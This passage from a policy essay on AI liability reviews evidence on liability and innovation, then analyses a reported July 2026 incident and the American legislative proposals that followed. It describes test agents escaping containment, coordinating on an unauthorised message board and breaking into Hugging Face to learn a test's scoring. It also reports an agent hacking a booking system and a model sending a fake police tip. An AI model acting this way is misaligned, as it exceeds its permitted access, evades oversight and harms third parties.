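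Employers can also lower their premiums without making anyone safer. Insurers charge more for dangerous jobs, so an employer can save money by describing a roofer as a clerk. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) found evidence of widespread misclassification by looking at workers who died or were hurt doing tasks outside their official duties. When the law made insurance more expensive, employers paid workers more for the risk of such tasks. A company could misdescribe an AI agent just as easily, by telling its insurer that the agent only drafts orders for a person to approve, even though it places them itself overnight. An insurer could check by asking for the agent's activity logs.

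### Liability and new products

Liability might also make companies too cautious to develop useful products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. Higher costs were associated with more product innovation at low to moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the average level in their sample, liability costs increased the share of resources that companies devoted to research and development by 15%.

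This pattern resembles the prediction in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that liability can raise or lower spending on safety. In that model, spending rises if companies can avoid most accident costs by taking more care, and falls if most of the costs are unavoidable. Viscusi and Moore's figures do not test this directly, because they measure research spending, which includes work on features unrelated to safety. Manufacturers of complicated products may also face more lawsuits and do more research, even if neither causes the other.

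The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used changes in state law to help identify cause and effect. Many American states limit what patients can recover for pain and suffering when a doctor injures them, which reduces doctors' exposure to large awards. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, they report that patenting in medical instruments fell by about 14% where such limits applied.

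Their explanation is that doctors facing large awards want devices that make mistakes less likely, and that inventors respond to this demand. Someone who profits from using a product can therefore affect its safety without helping to design it, as the logistics firm could by choosing a model with good safeguards. But patents are only a rough measure of safety. The fall shows that inventors patented less, but not how many of the missing inventions would have protected patients.

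Liability had the opposite effect on inventions when it extended to suppliers of implant materials. In the 1980s the company Vitek used Teflon from the chemical company DuPont in artificial jaw joints, many of which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, although it had neither designed nor made the joints. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling some materials for permanent implants.

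Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied patents before and after this rise in suppliers' legal risk. They found a large fall in innovation in medical implants but no significant change in patenting of the polymers. Implant makers lost access to materials, while suppliers kept inventing for their other customers. In 1998, Congress gave suppliers of implant materials special protection from lawsuits.

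The study measures the inventions patients lost but not the injuries they avoided, so it cannot show whether patients were worse off overall. Withdrawal from the market can be the right result, as it would be for ordering agents that do more harm than good. The implant case is more worrying because the suppliers left over lawsuits about someone else's design, and would have had the same reason to leave even if the next design had been safe.

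Lawsuits can affect competitors too. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that leading medical device companies introduced fewer new products after a lawsuit, and so did other companies selling the same type of device. Companies selling other types of device did not slow down, and patenting did not fall. The companies seem to have kept inventing but become more cautious about what they released. If AI developers reacted the same way, a large award over a companion chatbot might delay other companion chatbots without affecting coding agents.

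### Would model developers withdraw like polymer suppliers?

A developer that licenses a general model to thousands of businesses looks a little like DuPont. It supplies an ingredient, sees only part of what customers do with it, and may have far more money than the customer whose product caused the harm, so a victim's lawyer would have good reason to sue the developer. But a model developer is much more involved in the final product than DuPont was.

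| | Polymer supplier | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the risky market | A tiny part of its sales | Often a large part of its business |
| Effect on the finished product | Determines the properties of the material | Shapes how the product behaves and what it refuses to do |
| Power after the sale | Can stop supplying, but cannot change an implant already in a patient | Can update, restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers |
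| Information about use | Mostly what the buyer tells it | Can log use on its own servers, but not use of published weights |

Whether a supplier withdraws from a market probably depends most on how important that market is to it. Suppose a polymer supplier earns $10,000 a year from implant makers and has a 5% chance each year of a lawsuit that costs $1 million to defend. Its expected legal cost is $50,000 a year, so it stops selling to them, even if it would win every case. A developer that earns $5 million a year from ordering agents and faces the same risk would stay in the market. It could also raise its fees slightly or spend money to make a lawsuit less likely.

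Developers might still abandon small or risky uses, such as a medical product with few customers. The publisher of a free model most resembles the polymer supplier, because it earns little or nothing from each user and cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. The implant study is therefore a good reason for caution about strict liability for publishers, but a weaker reason to exempt a developer that charges for its agents and can switch them off.

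### Rare disasters and missing data

All of these studies relied on harms, or precautions against them, that occurred often enough for researchers to count. Thousands of plants reported their pollution every year, and governments recorded deaths at work. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that frontier AI is not yet causing frequent disasters and that the risk of future ones is very uncertain. But it cites environmental research as strong evidence that companies unable to pay for harm take too little care, and as evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

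Even fairly common accidents would be hard to study. If 1,000 firms each had a 2% chance a year of an agent destroying a stranger's records, there would be about 20 such accidents a year. Chance alone would often move that number up or down by four or five. A new liability rule that cut accidents by 15% would prevent three a year, and even ten years of data before the change and ten years after might not be enough to show the effect. A catastrophe with a one in 10,000 chance each year would almost certainly not happen during the study.

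Researchers would do better to study precautions, as Akey and Appel did when they looked at cleaner production processes. They could measure, for example, how many actions a firm's AI agents may take without approval, or how much testing a developer does before releasing a model. Researchers would still learn little about catastrophes from these measures, because a company might take precautions only against smaller accidents.

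As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured whether liability has changed what AI companies spend on safety. The argument that it has, or will, depends on theory and on evidence from other industries. A future study would need to separate spending on safety from spending on legal defence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. It reports that in cyber insurance this has led companies to bury the findings of investigations in case they became evidence of negligence.

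It may also be hard to find companies to compare. *Bestfoods* was useful to economists because a factory stays in one place, and its location determined which court's rule applied. A developer usually offers the same model across the country. If one state made developers strictly liable, they might add safeguards for customers everywhere. A comparison between states would then show no effect even if the law had worked. Deployers would be easier to study because many operate in only one state. Economists could compare how closely logistics firms on either side of a state border supervise the same agents.

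## The July 2026 agent break-in and the American liability proposals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Like the business in the ordering example, Hugging Face had nothing to do with the agents' work. But OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents and had not sold them to anyone, so no second company could share the liability. The case is hard because OpenAI had lost control of the agents and was earning nothing from them, so one could argue that neither the control test nor the benefit test applies.

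### The break-in and the official response

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The agents had escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

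Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, and were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. On either account, the attack arose from a task OpenAI had set.

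Members of Congress reacted within days. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which mostly concerns agents that shop for consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the act does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Warner's wider package would require secure testing of advanced models before release. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). These bills would give people more control before an incident but would not compensate Hugging Face.

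A coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, although it was still being tested. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents about the incident.

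The White House responded in October, after another company, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the suit's central allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested experimental technology without enough safeguards and monitoring to protect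 the public.

According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. If many of these incidents happened before July, they would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble. Later incidents could show that the danger continues, but not what the company knew at the time.

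Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta considers OpenAI itself a public nuisance because its practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. This argument does not require the state to prove that OpenAI controlled the agents during the attack. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court held manufacturers responsible for a nuisance in houses they did not control, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. The theory's weakness here is that the intrusion harmed one company and some of its customers, so Bonta has to show that a wider public right was also at stake.

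California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money or property, and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would be $400,000, but they could be far larger if it counted each misleading statement or each customer who relied on one. The suit would not make OpenAI pay damages to Hugging Face.

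OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company would continue to work with Bonta's office.

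The point about other labs may help OpenAI against a charge of carelessness, because courts consider what similar companies do, but it is not a complete defence. In 1932, an American appeals court held that tugboats without working radios were unseaworthy, although most tug owners had not yet adopted radios. Under enterprise liability, the point helps OpenAI's critics, because if every major lab loses control of some agents during tests, such losses are a characteristic risk of developing agents.

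California's choice of legal theory also suits a system that had no customers. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, which is already on the market, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the state's claims included negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance. A defective-product claim would be much harder to make about agents that OpenAI had not sold.

### OpenAI under the two tests

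OpenAI had authority over its agents throughout the attack. It had built them, set the test and owned the computers they started on. But it no longer had effective control, because the agents were acting outside the limits it had set. If the control test were applied only to the two and a half days of the attack, nobody might be held accountable. Applying it that way would also reward weak containment, since the sooner a company lost control of its agents, the less it would have to answer for.

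No human supervisor could have followed everything the agents did. Reading 70,000 messages and files for ten seconds each would take more than 190 hours, and the attack lasted about 60 hours. OpenAI had more control earlier, when it decided how many agents to run, how to isolate them and what would automatically stop the test. If the control test covers those decisions, it applies to OpenAI.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition leads to the same answer if someone at OpenAI understood both the danger and their own responsibility for it. The test measured cybersecurity skills, so its organisers had reason to know that the agents might be able to break into computers. It is less clear whether they should have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack on an outside company. As with the ordering agent, whether the condition is met may depend on how specific the foresight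 must be.

The result of the benefit test also depends on how one applies it. If a company were liable only for systems that bring in revenue, OpenAI would owe nothing, because nobody was paying for the agents under test. Companies would then have less reason to be careful during testing, when they know least about what a model will do.

OpenAI was nevertheless running the agents for its own advantage. A company tests models to learn what they can do, improve them and decide whether to sell them. If the benefit test covers the whole enterprise, testing models counts as part of the business, just as testing cars is part of making them. The case for holding OpenAI liable is stronger than the one against the Coast Guard in *Bushey*, because the agents were pursuing a task the company had given them, while the drunken sailor was not doing his employer's work.

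California's demand for OpenAI's profits raises the same question of scope. The company probably made no money from the attack itself. To recover a large sum, the state would have to connect OpenAI's wider earnings to the practices it challenges, for example by showing that customers paid for ChatGPT because they believed misleading statements about safety.

Strict liability for accidents during tests might discourage useful testing. Suppose an evaluation creates $1 million of expected harm to outsiders but lets the developer prevent $5 million of harm after release. A developer that pays for both kinds of harm will run the evaluation. If it pays only for harm during tests, it will save money by skipping the evaluation and releasing the model. This is a good reason to extend liability to deployment, but a weak reason to exempt tests.

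### Whether current law is enough

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Part of the appeal is that liability lets companies choose their own precautions.

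Competition with China is another argument against regulation. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), President Trump and several Republican senators want to hold back on new rules for this reason. On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". Courts cannot award damages for breaking a moral commitment, so the administration's position depends on whether existing law covers agents that act without instructions.

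Gabriel Weil, who would use punitive damages to make companies account for uninsurable risks, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. The law does not treat an agent as a person who can form an intent, and nobody has alleged that OpenAI's staff wanted to attack Hugging Face.

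Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agrees that proving intent could be a problem in criminal cases, but he is more optimistic about civil law. He told senators on 30 September that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both provide a basis for accountability. He still wants Congress to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute. He also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents, a rule that would not cover Hugging Face's losses.

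Courts could create strict liability themselves by treating AI development as abnormally dangerous, as they have with explosives. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that this would shift risk from the public to companies seeking fortunes from AI, which is close to the reasoning behind the benefit test. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. His point is strong because American courts often consider an activity's value to the community before calling it abnormally dangerous.

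Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, adds that a court does not always need to understand how a system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court might reason similarly about agents that escape from a test, but the case would be harder because, unlike traffic rules, standards for containing agents are not yet settled.

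Hugging Face could therefore have a good negligence claim if OpenAI's containment was careless. Weil's warning applies most clearly where a developer took reasonable care but its agents escaped anyway. In that case, the victim would probably bear the loss.

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Losing control of the system is therefore not an excuse in itself. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The law does not create strict liability, so a victim relying on negligence still has to prove carelessness.

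### The proposals

As of early December 2026, none of the federal proposals below was law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, although members can reintroduce it.

The oldest proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025 (Stone, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). Hawley later joined Senator Chris Murphy in proposing the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham reported on 1 October that they had introduced it (2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had only announced plans to do so.

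Two other federal proposals are drafts. Representative Lori Trahan published the CLAIM Act in October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures, which has no legal force until one of them adopts it. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out the bill's main terms.

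| Proposal or law | Who is liable | For what harm | Is reasonable care a defence? | How control matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill, July 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes only | No | Developers include companies that control a model |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm to third parties | No | No proof of control reported as a condition |
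| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Hacking | Yes for developers; operators must know of the danger | Developers must have reasonable safeguards |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, and property damage | Yes for careless design or warnings, no for a dangerously defective product | Deployers who alter or misuse a system can be liable |
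| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | Unintended actions against third parties | No such defence reported | Separate provisions put government evaluators inside companies |
| California's AB 316, in force | Whoever is liable under other law | Any harm for which other law allows a claim | Yes, where other law allows it | Autonomy is no defence |

The proposals focus on developers, mostly because developers shape the models and know more about them. None makes deployers strictly liable simply because they gain from running an agent. The Hawley-Murphy bill covers operators, but only those who know that their agents may do damage.

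### Which harms the proposals cover

The Future of Life Institute's main bill would not have helped Hugging Face. It applies only to a catastrophe that:

- kills at least 100 people;
- seriously injures at least 500;
- causes at least $1 billion in property damage; or
- significantly disrupts critical infrastructure.

A developer's model can meet these thresholds in a single event or over any 12-month period. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, justifies the focus on catastrophes by arguing that no individual victim or deployer can absorb or insure against such losses. The developer may not be able to either, and the bill would establish who owes the money without ensuring that they can pay it.

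The model bill applies to the development of powerful models as well as their release. If agents under test shut down a power grid for days, the developer would be strictly liable even though it had not sold the agents. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold may leave out some dangerous models.

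The CLAIM Act would probably fit the break-in much better, because it is not reported to require a catastrophe and does not excuse a developer that took reasonable care. It would also let the business in the ordering example seek its $10 million from the developer, though the business could collect only what the developer could pay.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would change the hacking statute so that prosecutors and victims would not always have to prove a human intended the attack. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills, so a case against it would depend mostly on whether its containment was reasonable.

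Roll Call describes an earlier outline, in which Hawley planned to make AI companies liable for "reckless design" and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a developer can be careless without being reckless. The difference matters especially in a bill with criminal penalties. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and prison is hard to justify for an honest mistake about which safeguards were reasonable.

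Ordinary users would have more protection. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. He wanted the place and chose to run the agent, so the benefit test favors holding him accountable. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, he would be liable only if he knew that the agent was likely to cause this kind of harm. The person who lost the place might have a claim against the developer, but only if its safeguards were unreasonable.

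### The AI LEAD Act's treatment of tests and deployers

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* might not cover the break-in. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds an AI system for its own commercial use, which describes OpenAI. But its strict liability covers systems that were dangerously defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI had not sold or distributed these agents. Similarly, to prove careless design, a claimant normally has to show that a safer design was possible when the developer sold or distributed the system, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable.

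Hugging Face might also be unable to sue in its own name. The bill is meant to cover harm to businesses and consumers, but its section on lawsuits lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, and doesn't mention companies. Congress could fix both problems by adding companies to that list and making the bill apply whenever a developer runs a system, even if the developer doesn't sell it.

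The bill would hold the developer liable first for harm caused by systems already on the market. In the ordering example, the logistics firm would ordinarily pay nothing, because it used the agents as the developer intended. It would become liable if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. If the developer were insolvent or outside the court's reach, the court could hold the firm liable to the same extent as the developer, and the firm could then try to recover the money.

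Like joint liability, this stand-in rule protects the harmed business if the developer runs out of money. But the victim still has to prove that the developer was careless, broke an express promise about its system or supplied a dangerously defective one, and proving that the firm gained from the agents would never be enough.

The bill would also prevent developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier. The date of the break-in would therefore not prevent a claim, although the bill's wording about sales might.

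### A defect in human control

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), makes human control part of the definition of a defective product. A court would consider whether a person had a "genuine capacity" to understand, direct and countermand the model well enough to prevent the harm. It would ask whether people had enough information, authority and time to intervene. It would also ask whether the controls worked under realistic conditions, so a stop button that nobody could practically use would not protect the developer.

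The night supervisor in the ordering example lacks something close to this. If the developer designed the agents for unattended use but gave customers no way to hold dangerous actions for approval, a court could treat the poor controls as evidence of a defect. The supervisor's theoretical ability to stop an agent would no longer count in the developer's favour. The bill therefore reduces the danger that an employee becomes a moral crumple zone, while keeping control as a ground of accountability.

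The same bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable if each contributed to the harm. They would divide the damages according to their part in causing the harm, their contribution to the defect and their access to information about the model. The bill would also void contracts that require customers to cover a developer's liability. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and a court could draw unfavourable conclusions from missing ones, so developers would gain less by choosing not to look for problems.

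### Industry and libertarian objections

Developers and their supporters worry that liability without clear limits will discourage useful products. When Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers whose tools professionals use, her office argued that "outdated liability rules discourage innovation", according to NBC News. Her bill would not have protected developers that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. According to The Fulcrum's summary, a federal policy framework also warns against open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. OpenAI cannot rely on the misuse argument here, since no outsider had misused its agents.

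The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would go further in protecting developers. It would exempt them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes other state proposals to protect companies that follow risk management practices. Such rules give companies more certainty, but a developer could publish a sensible protocol, follow it carelessly and leave a victim with the loss.

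Libertarians commonly object that strict liability turns companies into insurers for harms they could not have prevented, and gives judges and trial lawyers too much influence over new technology. They usually prefer negligence, contracts and voluntary insurance, but contracts cannot protect an outsider who never signed one, such as Hugging Face. The concern that liability discourages innovation has more support, although the studies of medical devices suggest that liability can also encourage it.

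The objection is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban such models, according to 葉. They argued that these models strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they may do the opposite. The letter opposed a ban rather than liability, but heavy liability could have a similar effect on a publisher that earns nothing from downloads.

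The Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by published weights, including modified versions, for five years after release. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion catastrophe, the publisher's expected liability would be $1 million a year, or $5 million over the five years. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training could afford that. But because it gives the weights away, it couldn't recover the money by charging more, so it might keep them private unless it expected victims to have trouble tracing attacks to its model.

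Small firms have less reason to fear the institute's main bill, which exempts deployers, universities and most start-ups, than the AI LEAD Act. The Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include ordinary software that uses statistical methods to make recommendations, and its liability rules have no exemption for small developers. A small clinic that uses a diagnostic tool as intended could also be held liable in place of a bankrupt developer. Axios raises a harder case, in which a business builds an agent on an open model running in another company's cloud and the agent harms a stranger. A cap on liability or compulsory insurance could keep the business from ruin, but if Congress exempted small firms instead, the stranger might have nobody to sue.
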